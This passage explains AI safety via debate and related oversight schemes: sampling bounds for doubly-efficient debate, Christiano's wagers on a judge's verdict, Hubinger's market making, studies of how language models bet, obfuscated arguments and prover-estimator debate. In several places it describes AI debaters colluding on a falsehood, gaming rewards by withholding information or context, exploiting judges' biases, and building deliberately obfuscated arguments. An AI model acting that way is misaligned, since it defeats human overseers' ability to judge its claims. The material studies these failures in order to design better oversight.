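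The honest debaters also have to sample their own predictions of the oracle's answers to work out which probabilities to state or challenge. For a million-step process with K equal to 1, they draw about 80 million predictions in the proof at each step that consults the oracle. This counts as efficient in complexity theory because it multiplies the length of the process only by K², a logarithm and a constant.

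A judge needs far fewer samples, about 740, for the more ordinary aim of estimating a probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent draws, the share of yes answers among n draws differs from the true probability by ε or more with probability at most 2 × exp(−2nε²). Setting ε to 0.05 and the bound to 0.05 gives n = ln 40 ÷ 0.005, or about 740.

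Most of the difference between 740 and 20 million draws comes from precision. The verifier in the proof has to estimate the probability to within 1/1,200, which is 60 times finer than 0.05. The number of draws grows with the square of the precision, so the verifier needs 3,600 times as many. The proof also requires 98% confidence, which raises the 740 draws to about 920, and it uses a looser bound than Hoeffding's, which requires six times as many draws. Multiplying 920 by 3,600 and by six gives about 20 million.

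A panel of 740 is enough to test one stated probability, but it cannot replace the 20 million samples in the proof. The proof allows for errors in A's figures up to eight times the verifier's own sampling error. If the verifier is accurate only to within 0.05, A's figures could be off by 0.4, which with K equal to 1 could turn a likely yes into a likely no. Setting d to 15 instead of 150 and using Hoeffding's bound reduces the number of samples the same argument needs to about 33,000. An honest A with a true claim then wins at least 57% of the time, and a false claim wins at most 46%.

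The 20 million is therefore a constant that makes a proof work, not a recommended panel size. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, mainly to learn the language. The Lean version uses different constants, and they advise readers who are unsure to trust those. According to Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the code's documentation, the Lean code proves that the protocol gives the right verdicts but does not cover memory use, and it counts only questions to the oracle when measuring the work required.

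*Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023) calls the theorem fairly simple and the paper a baby step. In the code posted there, Alice gives a probability. If Bob accepts it, the program draws the next result with that probability. If Bob rejects it, the program calls the verifier and ends the debate. The program makes the random draw itself instead of using a number that the two debaters produce together, so the Lean proof does not depend on the debaters' copies being unable to communicate.

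### The caffeine example

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier studies. A researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students and writes a plan:

1. Search the literature for studies of caffeine and learning in college students.
2. Leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks.
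3. Combine the results with a random effects model, a statistical method that lets the true effect differ between studies.
4. Look for features of the studies that explain why their results differ.

This plan is the process M. A carries it out and lists everything relevant to each step, such as the passages that justify including a study. B checks each step. The text usually shows whether a study is a randomised trial, but whether it has a clear flaw is a matter of judgement, so that question goes to the oracle. In the example, A leaves out a study and states a probability of 3/4 that a person would say it contains a clear flaw. B stops the debate, and the verifier sends the question to human raters. If the share who say the study has a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4, A wins. Otherwise, B wins.

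If A states that 3/4 of raters would call the study flawed, then with 740 raters and a margin of 0.05, A wins if between 518 and 592 of them do. This happens at least 95% of the time if the true share is 3/4. If the true share is only 60%, about 444 raters will call the study flawed, and A almost never wins. With 20 raters and the same margin, A wins if 14, 15 or 16 of them call it flawed. A then loses 44% of the time when the true share is 3/4 and wins 23% of the time when it is 60%. Small panels are thus close to useless for telling these two shares apart, though they could still catch A stating 3/4 when almost nobody sees a flaw.

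The researcher can also leave the plan to A and ask only whether caffeine improves learning. A then writes a plan and justifies each part of it. The process M becomes an instruction to check that every part of the justification is clearly correct, and then to carry out the plan. B can stop the debate at a bad argument for the plan or at a bad decision in carrying it out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove the same guarantees for this version, provided a person with enough time could have checked the whole justification.

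Raters disagree about flaws in studies to roughly this degree. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, has a standard tool for rating the risk that a trial's design biased its result. *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database* compares the ratings that different reviews gave to the same physical therapy trials. The ratings matched for 90% of trials on whether staff could foresee which group the next patient would join, but for only 62% on whether missing outcome data was a problem, which is the issue with the dropouts in the drug trial. If 3/4 of raters would call a study flawed, two raters picked at random agree 62.5% of the time. The match is only rough, because the tool allows more than two ratings and some trials are easier to rate than others.

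The answer also depends on whom the verifier asks. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* compares risk-of-bias ratings of 108 physical therapy trials by Cochrane reviewers and an outside panel. The Cochrane reviewers rated 66 trials as high risk, and the panel rated 31 as high risk. The two groups' overall ratings agreed barely more often than they would by chance. For a trial picked at random from the 108, a debater who put the probability of a "high risk" rating at 0.6 would be about right for the first group and about twice too high for the second. The rules therefore have to specify the raters before A states any probability, or each debater will argue for the group that suits it.

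### An oracle that can answer again

The protocol needs an oracle whose answers are independent draws from the same distribution when the verifier repeats a question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human raters as such an oracle by imagining that each question goes to a randomly chosen person. They note that developers already treat people's ratings this way when they train language models on human feedback.

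In the drug case, a simulation meets the condition if each run uses fresh random numbers. The question of how clinicians would read patient 117's file also meets it, if there are enough clinicians. Checking whether the file contains the word "relapse" takes only one look, since the answer will not change. The relapse rate on the drug is harder to sample because, although each new patient gives a fresh answer, getting several hundred of them takes a replication. Nobody can repeat a single event, such as whether one patient relapses this year.

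Raters who discuss a study, or who learned about flaws from the same textbook, tend to make the same mistakes, so their answers are not independent. If the correlation between any two raters' answers is 0.05, 740 raters give the judge about as much information as 20 independent ones. Adding more raters hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would give only as much information as 20 independent ones.

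AI raters would be cheaper. Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, tested four language models on the same kind of rating, which they describe as time-consuming and inconsistent even among experts. But asking one model 740 times measures how often that model gives a particular answer, which may differ from how often people would give it. Using several models helps only if they make different errors. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, argue that AI outputs may be more correlated than human ones because AI systems share weights, training data and training processes.

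Sampling also reduces only random error. If 3/4 of raters see a flaw in a sound study because they misunderstand the same statistical method, a larger panel will estimate that fraction more precisely, and A will win by predicting the misunderstanding. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the oracle answers some questions wrongly.

In *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, the UK's AI Security Institute sketches a way to handle this if people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and nobody knows which ones. B may replace the human answer with its own on at most a fraction ε of all questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, A wins only with an argument that would survive any such set of errors. A copy of B, saved before the debate begins, decides which answers to replace. The verifier can test how often it replaces them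 by sampling questions, much as it would test A's probability.

The post acknowledges that its proposal has a weakness, because the fraction ε depends on which questions people count. Human raters might be right about 99% of the studies they normally see, while trained debaters steer almost every dispute towards the other 1%. The verifier can observe which questions debaters raise, but it is harder to know how often people answer those correctly. A reader asked how anyone could measure ε when there is often no known right answer. One reply was that larger teams of experts with more time could sometimes supply better answers, at least for a sample of the questions.

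## Betting on what the judge will conclude

Sampling can test a stated probability, but each test takes hundreds of answers from raters. A judge with limited time also needs to know which disputes are worth hearing. Paul Christiano proposed in *Of arguments and wagers* (2020) that the two sides bet on what the judge would decide. He wrote the post in 2014, four years before his debate paper with Irving and Amodei, and had in mind people who delegate decisions to very intelligent machines.

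Suppose the judge in the trial case would need to spend an hour on the arguments to work out whether the drug halves relapse. The simplest version of the proposal has three steps.

1. The judge offers the agent and the critic the same bet: "If I win the argument I get $100; if I lose I pay $100."
2. If either side refuses, the judge declares the case settled and hears nothing.
3. If both accept, the judge hears them out and decides. The side that wins the argument also wins the bet.

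An agent that knows it miscounted the dropouts, and expects the critic to show this, should refuse.

An even bet shows only whether each side thinks its chance is better than half, so the judge varies the odds. At 2:1, a debater risks $2 to win $1, which is a fair bet for someone with a two-thirds chance of winning. If both sides accept these odds, the judge can bet against each of them, since they can't both have a two-thirds chance.

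| Verdict | Agent's bet | Critic's bet | Judge's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is right | Judge pays $1 | Judge collects $2 | +$1 |
| The critic is right | Judge collects $2 | Judge pays $1 | +$1 |

Suppose one side puts its chance of winning at p and the other puts its own at q. The judge can sell each side a ticket that pays $1 if that side wins, at prices p and q. The judge collects p + q, pays out $1 and keeps p + q − 1 whichever side wins, so the judge has no financial reason to favour either side. If an hour of the judge's time is worth $60 and each side puts its chance at two-thirds, tickets that pay $180 cover the hour. Each side buys one for $120, so the judge takes in $240, pays out $180 and keeps $60.

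Small bets reveal little about what a debater believes, because a debater may accept bad odds for the chance to persuade the judge. Christiano guesses that someone would risk ten cents to win one cent whatever they believed. The judge therefore keeps raising the stakes. If the two sides end up willing to bet at nearly the same odds, the judge learns from those odds how likely the case is to convince them, without hearing it. Otherwise, the gap between the two sides' bets grows large enough to pay for a hearing, and the judge hears the case.

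Debaters also have a reason to settle their differences first. If each thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, they pay $1.20 between them for tickets that return $1, and the judge keeps 20 cents. They could save that money by doing more research, consulting an expert or paying the judge for an opinion on one key issue, and adjusting their odds.

### Bets on parts of the argument

Christiano thinks bets on the whole claim save some time at best, but bets on its parts could save much more. Either side may make a claim at any point, and the other may offer a counterclaim that it thinks represents the evidence better. They then bet on which version the judge would prefer. The agent might say that the twelve dropouts' files are too incomplete to count, and the critic might say that ten of the twelve clearly record a relapse. If both sides accept odds of nine to one in favour of the critic's version,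 the judge can use that and move on.

The judge picks the version that is more helpful as a summary within the original argument. They can use facts learned during the debate, but must read the claim as they would have read it at the start. In Christiano's example, Bob says that an algorithm is efficient and Alice disagrees. Bob can't win by explaining that "efficient" is a technical term, unless the judge would have understood it that way from the beginning. Cross-examination deals with the same trick, but this rule relies on the judge to remember their first reading.

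In the post's main example, two experts disagree about how many trees there are in North America, and the judge knows nothing about it. If both experts know the facts and one of them lies, they can split the total into Canada, the United States and Mexico. The liar has to misstate at least one of the three figures, and shouldn't be willing to bet much on it. If the liar does bet, the experts split that figure again, for example into trees east and west of the Mississippi, and continue until they disagree about the trees on one hill. The dispute narrows as it does in the trial, where eight halvings lead to one patient's file, except that the bets may settle it at any level before the judge has to look.

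Christiano adds that real experts would have different information and would probably not divide the question by geography. They might instead combine estimates from several methods. If they agree on an estimate after talking, the judge can use it. If they don't, each expects to win the argument only with some probability, and bets on the claims that depend on that estimate have to reflect the uncertainty. Later work on pricing subclaims tries to prove when this is safe.

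### Paying in minutes

In a long argument, the judge can replace dollars with attention points, each worth perhaps one minute of the judge's time. The initial allocation equals the total time the judge is willing to spend. The judge hears a dispute only if the profit from betting against both sides exceeds the minutes needed to hear it. A debater who runs out of points can make no more claims.

Luck could decide the outcome if debaters put too many points on one claim. Christiano suggests staking at most about 1/√N of the pool on each of N comparable claims. Over N even bets of size s, wins and losses partly cancel, so the typical net gain or loss is about s√N. This equals the whole pool when s is 1/√N of it.

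Suppose each debater in the trial starts with 120 points, each representing one minute of the judge's attention, and they dispute 100 claims. With stakes limited to 12 points per claim, a debater could stake 1,200 points in total, or 20 hours of attention, from a pool of two hours. But the limit is generous. If all 100 bets were coin flips at 12 points, a debater would run out of points about 32% of the time, compared with about 5% at six points.

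The post leaves some details open, such as how the judge knows in advance how long a dispute will take. The judge could guess, or the debaters could bet on that too.

### When the judge's belief tracks the fact

As Christiano says explicitly, the debaters are betting on what the judge will believe, so their bets can be settled the same afternoon. These bets save the judge's attention and show how confident each side is, but the evidence still comes from the same 400 patients.

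The price can predict the judge's decision well even if it is a poor estimate of whether the claim is true. Suppose a claim has a 30% chance of being true, but judges accept such claims 80% of the time. A debater who sells tickets at 30 cents, each paying $1 if the judge accepts the claim, loses an average of 50 cents per ticket. Over many cases, successful bettors will put the probability of acceptance at 0.8.

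The two numbers should be close for claims that the judge can check, such as the count of relapses in the files. For the claim that the drug halves relapse in patients generally, the judge's only evidence is the trial. If the trial makes the claim 70% likely, a judge who rules for the more likely side will always accept it, and the price will approach one dollar. The judge could avoid this by stating a probability instead of a verdict and paying in proportion, so that a one-dollar ticket returns 70 cents.

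The judge's errors also affect the price. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, gave 369 people one debate each about a detective story with a known culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a style meant to exploit a bias, such as heavy jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing that it kept returning to. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The researchers kept only debates in which the style had already changed at least one AI judge's mind, so ordinary use of jargon probably matters less. But training a debater on verdicts would also select for styles that sway the judge. Bettors who expect this effect will include it in their price, which would then be a good forecast of a biased verdict.

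### Wealth, caution and collusion

One reader of the post objected that the odds would not reflect any probability, because they depend on which side is richer or more willing to take risks. If the honest side in the $60 hearing could risk only $50 instead of $120, the bets would raise just $25 for the judge's time, and the judge would never hear the case.

Christiano replied that the scheme works if one of the two sides is willing to risk as much as the judge's time is worth. If all the believers in a claim together will risk less than that, the scheme fails unless the judge risks some of their own attention by handing out a budget of minutes. Giving both sides the same budget is a good answer to the problem of wealth, but it does less about caution. Another reader pointed out that someone who is 99% sure might refuse to risk $80 to win $1, although the bet gains 19 cents on average, because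 an opponent's willingness to bet at those odds is evidence that the 99% is too high. Odds in such a market would therefore be less extreme than the bettors' first opinions. The same reader expected the difference to be small if arguments take little time to prepare and the bettors have large pools to bet from.

The first reader's other objection was that the scheme suits yes-or-no questions. On anything more complicated, the two experts could cooperate to mislead the judge, a possibility the reader found especially worrying with AI systems. Christiano agreed that the scheme works only if one of the experts argues for the truth. With two possible answers, it fails if both experts want the judge to believe the same false one. With more answers than experts, it is less likely that any expert happens to favour the right one. Christiano is relying on some experts wanting to argue for the truth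 because it is true.

The rules make collusion easy. If the agent and critic agree on a false count, they can quote the same odds and the judge will never check it. They also keep the money that a dispute would have paid the judge, so the incentive to talk things out, which Christiano lists as an advantage, rewards agreeing on a lie as much as agreeing on the truth. In a zero-sum game, a debater gains by breaking such an agreement, but only if it expects the judge to see the truth afterwards.

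### Market making

Evan Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed a different way to bet on a judge's belief. The name comes from market makers, dealers who post the prices at which others can trade. One model posts a prediction of what the judge will finally think, and a second, the trader, looks for arguments that will change that prediction.

1. The market maker predicts that the judge will end up giving a probability of 0.8 to the claim that the drug halves relapse.
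2. The trader writes the argument that it expects to change the prediction most, and raises the twelve dropouts.
3. The market maker lowers its prediction to 0.3. The trader's reward is the size of the change, 0.5.
4. They repeat this until the predictions stop changing. If the trader can only show that two of the files are ambiguous and the prediction rises to 0.35, it earns another 0.05.
5. The judge reads the arguments and states a final probability p\*, say 0.35.

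For each prediction p, the market maker receives a penalty of −p\* ln p − (1 − p\*) ln(1 − p), which is lowest when p equals p\*. Here the penalty is 1.12 for the first prediction and 0.65 for the last, so the market maker does best by predicting 0.35 from the start. After training, the developers discard the trader and question the market maker alone. If the method works, its answer is what the judge would think after hearing every argument the trader could have made.

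Market making, like Christiano's wagers, settles bets by what the judge believes. A wager often ends with no verdict, because one side refuses or both accept similar odds, but in market making the judge's final opinion is the training signal. That opinion is a probability, so a claim that is 70% likely on the evidence can get a price of 0.7. No debater has to defend a fixed answer. Hubinger thinks the result could be better than in ordinary debate, which covers only the two positions the debaters choose, but accepts that some false arguments may convince people more than any true one, even after they have heard every reply.

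A trader rewarded for changing the prediction has an incentive to release information slowly if it maximizes its total reward over all rounds. Arguments that move the prediction from 0.8 to 0.3, back to 0.8 and down to 0.3 again earn 1.5, three times as much as moving it to 0.3 directly. Hubinger therefore wants a trader that optimizes only for the current step, and suggests using the market maker to help people check that it does.

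Even a trader like this may mislead the judge in the short run. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which the judge's estimate starts at 0.1. One fact alone would raise it to 0.4, but the same fact with its context would raise it only to 0.2. A seller who knows both and is rewarded for the immediate effect does better by leaving out the context, earning 0.3 instead of 0.1 under Hubinger's rule. Another round helps, because the trader can then earn 0.2 by supplying the context, but an omission in the last round goes uncorrected. The paper proposes a more general version of market making, which it describes as still imperfect.

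A reader of Hubinger's post objected that market making may require the judge to read more than debate does. A debate judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better, and halving the group eight times can settle a dispute over a count of 200 patients. In market making, the judge has to reach the right answer from what they have read, which could mean reading all 200 files. Hubinger replied that the trader could cite the market maker's own predictions for each half of the patients. The reader answered that the judge would then be trusting unchecked numbers, and that two wrong predictions could support each other.

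The other difficulty is that the trader gets no reward if the market maker is right from the start. The reader expected the trader to vary its arguments at random, so that the market maker could never reliably predict which ones the judge would see. Hubinger answered that a trader would do this only if it took account of its effect on the market maker's policy, and that the training should rule out this kind of reasoning. The reader was not convinced that ordinary training would do so.

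Small experiments have tested parts of the scheme. Holmes, in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, a 2024 course project, showed that openly available language models can play both roles, but didn't include the training. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, used the same model as market maker and trader for up to ten rounds, stopping when the last three predictions were within 0.2 of each other. They compared the market maker's last answer with its first on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. Models in the Qwen family gained 6 to 10 percentage points on average. The GPT and Llama families mostly gained between one and five points, and lost about one point on one set. The results show that a model sometimes improves its answers after arguing with a copy of itself. But because no judge took part and nobody trained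 the models, they are little evidence of whether the market maker's prediction would match a person's final belief.

### How well language models bet

Both schemes need debaters who know roughly how likely they are to win. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 three-round debates among ten language models on six policy questions. After each speech, a model privately stated its chance of winning as a bet from 0 to 100. The researchers also ran debates between identical copies of a model, with three variations in what the copies knew.

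| Debate | Average bet after first speech | Average bet after last speech | Debates in which both sides ended at 75 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 83.3 | 61.7% |
| Identical copies | 64.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| Identical copies, told their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 | 0% |
| Identical copies, each shown the other's bets | 63.5 | 74.2 | 33.3% |

Two well-calibrated debaters who have read the same arguments should give chances of winning that add up to about 100%. The models that Prasad and Nguyen tested became more confident as they heard more of the case against them. Human college debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident, at about 65% on average, but their estimates varied much more. Prasad and Nguyen's best remedy was to ask each model to consider why its opponent might win, which reduced the rise in confidence over the debate to about three percentage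 points.

Under Christiano's rules, such debaters would call in the judge far too often. If both are 83% confident, tickets that pay about $90 are enough to cover a $60 hearing, and the two sides would almost never agree on the odds. But the models in this study dated from early 2025 or before, and they lost nothing when they were wrong. AI juries also disagreed so much about who had won that the researchers couldn't tell whether the more confident side was more often right.

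Two studies of debates with known answers suggest that a model's confidence is often a poor guide to whether it is correct. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), a model's confidence after two rounds correlated at 0.69 with its confidence after the first round, but at only 0.10 with whether it was correct. Answers given with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, a lower rate than for answers given with 60 to 70% confidence. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that between 79% and 96% of its models' confidence scores were exactly 100. On a set of hard mathematics problems, one model reported an average confidence of 98.1 and got 14.4% right.

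Models do better when they answer questions alone, and the newer ones can do well. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer at 0.105, but five scored worse than random guessing. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were underconfident on the easiest questions and overconfident on hard ones, which are the kind likely to reach a judge. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they gave themselves a 34% chance of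 being right, but the real chance was about 10%.

Debaters who choose which subclaims to bet on would also tend to choose those they have overrated. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It then estimated its chance on each and tried them all. On the 87 that were still open and clearly stated, the estimates averaged 61.7%, and it solved nine, or 10.3%. If it had bought a ticket on each one that paid $1 for a solution, at a price equal to its estimate, it would have paid about $54 and received $9. Some of this error probably arose because the model picked the conjectures it felt best about. The estimates were still useful for ranking, since a conjecture that the model solved had a higher estimate than one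 it failed to solve 71% of the time.

The size of a bet can also indicate how likely it is to be right. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, gave three models a million fictional coins each and let them bet, at even odds, on whether other models would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly. Bets of up to 1,000 coins were right 74% of the time, and 168 of the 170 bets of 40,000 or more were right. This was a small pilot, and the models learned the correct results after each of the four rounds, feedback that a debater waiting for a second trial wouldn't have.

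The link between stake and confidence was less consistent in real markets. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four AI agents bet on football matches. The correlation between an agent's confidence and its stake was 0.85 for Grok and just over 0.5 for Gemini and ChatGPT. For Claude it was −0.20, because Claude bet more on unlikely results that it thought the market had underpriced. Claude was also the only agent to lose money overall. A judge could therefore have inferred confidence from the size of the stake for Grok but not for Claude.

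The limit on stakes would matter for such bettors. The Kelly criterion, a standard formula for sizing bets, sets the share of their money to stake according to their advantage over the market price. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) points out that the formula can make bets much too large when bettors misjudge that advantage. If a ticket costs 60 cents, the formula tells someone who believes the chance is 0.8 to stake half their money, but if the chance is really 0.6, they should stake nothing. Letting models choose their stakes may also encourage them to chase their losses. In a slot-machine game in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), a Llama model's bets grew much faster as a share of its balance when it could choose their size.

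Developers can also train models to bet better. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach debating models to express more confidence in correct answers than in incorrect ones. This training requires questions with known answers. Developers would need to test separately whether the calibration carries over to a dispute like the one about the dropouts, where the only immediate feedback is the judge's verdict.

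## Prover-estimator debate and the pricing of subclaims

Christiano's example of the trees works because a liar has to misstate at least one figure, and the other expert knows which one. In the physics debates between people, however, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody could find. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* (2020) that this problem remained after they had dealt with evasion and ambiguous wording.

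An obfuscated argument reaches a conclusion that both debaters know is wrong, but only a few of its many steps are flawed and neither debater knows which. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument. The judge therefore sees nearly the same debate in both cases. Checking individual steps rarely reveals the difference, because almost all the steps in the obfuscated argument are also right.

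As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. Correct arguments were also hard to defend. In the ones they wrote out, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a small claim to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to ask. They wrote these arguments themselves, for a small set of puzzles, and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The examples show that people can construct obfuscated arguments, but not how often a trained AI system would.

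One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the other side's argument is of this kind. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater's reasons would be hard to defend. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will not, but be unable to prove this to a layperson.

To build an obfuscated argument, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. They argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies their answer, then defend both parts in the same way. In a formal version, the debater wants to prove a false statement F and picks a statement A that is equally likely to be true or false. The argument has two steps, "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". Exactly one of them is false,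 but only someone who knows whether A is true can tell which. Splitting both steps again, using new statements that are equally likely to be true or false, gives four steps, one of which is false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 steps, and a judge who checks one at random will find nothing wrong 99.9% of the time.

### A factor that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Computers can quickly show that such a number is not prime without finding its factors, but there is no known efficient way to find them.

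The honest debater says that the number has factors, citing the result of a test and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says that the number has no factors and splits this claim into two parts, that there are none below some number X and that there are none above it, choosing X so that both parts look equally likely. Both debaters have run the test, so both know that at least one part is false. But to object to the right part, the honest debater would need to know which side of X a factor is on. A debater who always knew this could find the factor by halving the range about 1,024 times, and nobody can find the factor.

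The same halving exposed the false count of primes up to 20, where the honest debater could count the primes in each half. Here, the honest debater has to guess at every step and will almost certainly end up defending the wrong objection.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate. The honest debater could point out that factoring is known to be hard, while the proof about the test is fairly easy to check, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is stronger evidence than failing to find factors. They expect practical cases to be harder to tell apart, and mention incorrect proofs that people believed for years.

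One way to avoid obfuscation is to make the argument short enough to check completely. If the debaters can write out every step, a model trained to imitate a human reader can check them all, and the protocol doesn't need a clever way to choose which step to examine. The 2023 protocol does this by having a debater go through the whole process step by step. But it gives up the main advantage of narrowing, which is that nobody has to write out the whole argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters have the computing power to verify, which is much less than they had hoped based on the results on PSPACE and NEXP.

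### How Alice and Bob trade on subclaims

Prover-estimator debate is designed to still narrow the dispute, but without requiring anyone to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published it in June 2025 and corrected it in July 2026. The prover, Alice, answers the question and breaks her answer into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only assigns probabilities to them. This reverses the roles in their 2023 protocol, since the claim's opponent now states the probabilities and its defender chooses which one to dispute.

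1. Alice answers yes or no. Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes. A program that both sides trust draws a yes or a no with that probability, and Alice gets a small opening reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
3. She splits the claim into subclaims, with a rule for combining their answers.
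4. Bob states a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. This also fixes a probability for each subclaim taken alone.
5. The program draws one combination. The outcome is 1 if that combination makes the current claim true, and 0 otherwise. Alice and Bob settle a bet on this outcome.
6. Alice picks one subclaim. It becomes the current claim, and they return to step 2.
7. In the last round, there is no further splitting. A copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the evidence for the claim, and a person judges it. This judgement settles the last bet.

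Alice's reward in a round is

r^k × A × (outcome − p),

and Bob loses whatever she gains. Here, p is Bob's probability for the current claim, and A is 1 if Alice called it too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 if she called it about right. The rounds count down from k = d, where d is the depth of the debate, to k = 0. The number r is 1/ρ, where ρ measures stability: if Bob's probability for each subclaim is off by at most some small amount, his probability for the whole claim is off by at most ρ times that amount.

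Leaving aside the factor r^k, this reward is a bet at Bob's price. Suppose Bob says 0.6 and Alice says this is too low. She gains 0.4 if the outcome is 1 and loses 0.6 if it is 0, as if she had paid 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the claim holds. Saying the price is too high is like selling the ticket, so she gains 0.6 if the outcome is 0 and loses 0.4 if it is 1. She can profit on average only if Bob's price is wrong and she knows in which direction. In Christiano's scheme, the judge offers bets to both sides, but here Bob sets every price and only Alice decides whether to buy or sell.

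Until the last round, Bob's own probabilities for the subclaims determine the outcome. The early bets therefore test whether his probability for a claim is consistent with his probabilities for its parts. Only the last bet compares one of his probabilities with a person's judgment of the evidence.

### Why Bob need not find the flaw

Suppose the agent in the drug trial, playing Alice, lists 20 patients in the drug group as having relapsed and claims that the list is correct for all 200. The clinics' summary gives a total of 21, so both debaters know that the list misses one patient. Assume that reading all the files is too much work for either of them, so neither knows which patient is missing.

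Alice splits the claim into four subclaims, one for each group of 50 patients. In an ordinary debate with narrowing, Bob would have to choose a group to attack. Three rounds of four-way splits produce 64 small groups, so if Bob guesses, he has a 1 in 64 chance of finding the missing patient. Otherwise, Alice wins with a claim that both of them know is false.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob says that exactly one of the four groups contains the mistake, and that it is equally likely to be in any of them. Each group then has a 0.75 chance of being correct, but the whole list has no chance. Bob divides the probability in the same way at each later step. If Alice picks a group of 50, it has a 0.25 chance of containing the mistake, so each quarter of it has a 0.0625 chance.

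| Bet on whether the list is right for | Bob's price | Stake (r^k, with ρ = 4) | What settles the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 patients | 0 | 1/64 | A draw from Bob's prices for groups of 50 |
| A group of 50 | 0.75 | 1/16 | A draw from his prices for groups of 12 or 13 |
| A group of 12 or 13 | 0.94 | 1/4 | A draw from his prices for groups of 3 or 4 |
| A group of 3 or 4 | 0.98 | 1 | The judge, who reads the files |

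If Alice knows no more than Bob, she gains nothing on average from any of these bets. In the last row, for instance, she can buy at 63/64. She gains 1/64 if the three or four files are in order, which happens 63 times out of 64, and loses 63/64 otherwise. She also misses the opening reward, because Bob's price for the whole list was 0. She would have received 1/256 if she had said that the list was wrong.

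Bob has given probabilities that Alice can't fault, but he hasn't found the missing patient. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always do this against a given Alice without using too much more computation than she does. In their terms, his probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth by Alice, meaning that on average over many questions, she can't tell whether a set of answers came from the truth or from Bob's probabilities. An experienced code reviewer is in a similar position when a program puts everything into one enormous function. They may not be able to point to a bug, but can fairly say that there probably is one.

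This works only if Alice does not know more than Bob. If she left the patient off the list on purpose, she can pick a group she knows is correct in every round. In the last round she buys at 63/64 and is certain to gain 1/64, which is four times what she would have earned by admitting that the list is wrong. A reader asked about this case on the AI Alignment Forum, where Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarized the work in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Irving replied that the two debaters are meant to be the same model, or similar ones, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's thoughts or her context. He said that if Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may win with arguments that Bob can't defend against. In the drug case, Bob might ask copies of Alice which groups they would pick, and lower his price for the group they all avoid.

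### Why the stakes grow

Suppose instead that the list is right, because the clinics' summary was a misprint, and that Alice can show this for any group of patients. If Bob is honest, he prices the whole list at 1 and Alice receives the opening reward. If he is dishonest, he can quote the same prices as in the table but price the whole list at 0, which denies her the 1/256.

Alice can't catch Bob in the first three bets, because each price is consistent with the next set of prices. But his error shrinks to a quarter of its size at each level, from 1 on the whole list to 1/4 on a group of 50, 1/16 on a group of 12 or 13, and 1/64 on the last group. Alice buys at 63/64, the judge finds the files in order, and she gains 1/64. Bob pays that 1/64, which is four times the 1/256 he avoided paying.

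If the stakes had all been equal, Bob would have saved a whole unit at the start and lost only 1/64 of a unit at the end, so he would have gained by lying. Multiplying the stake by ρ each round exactly offsets his ability to divide his error. Here ρ is 4, because all four subclaims have to be true and four small errors can add up to one that is four times as large. If he becomes honest at an earlier round, his new prices will contradict the old one, and he will lose at that point instead.

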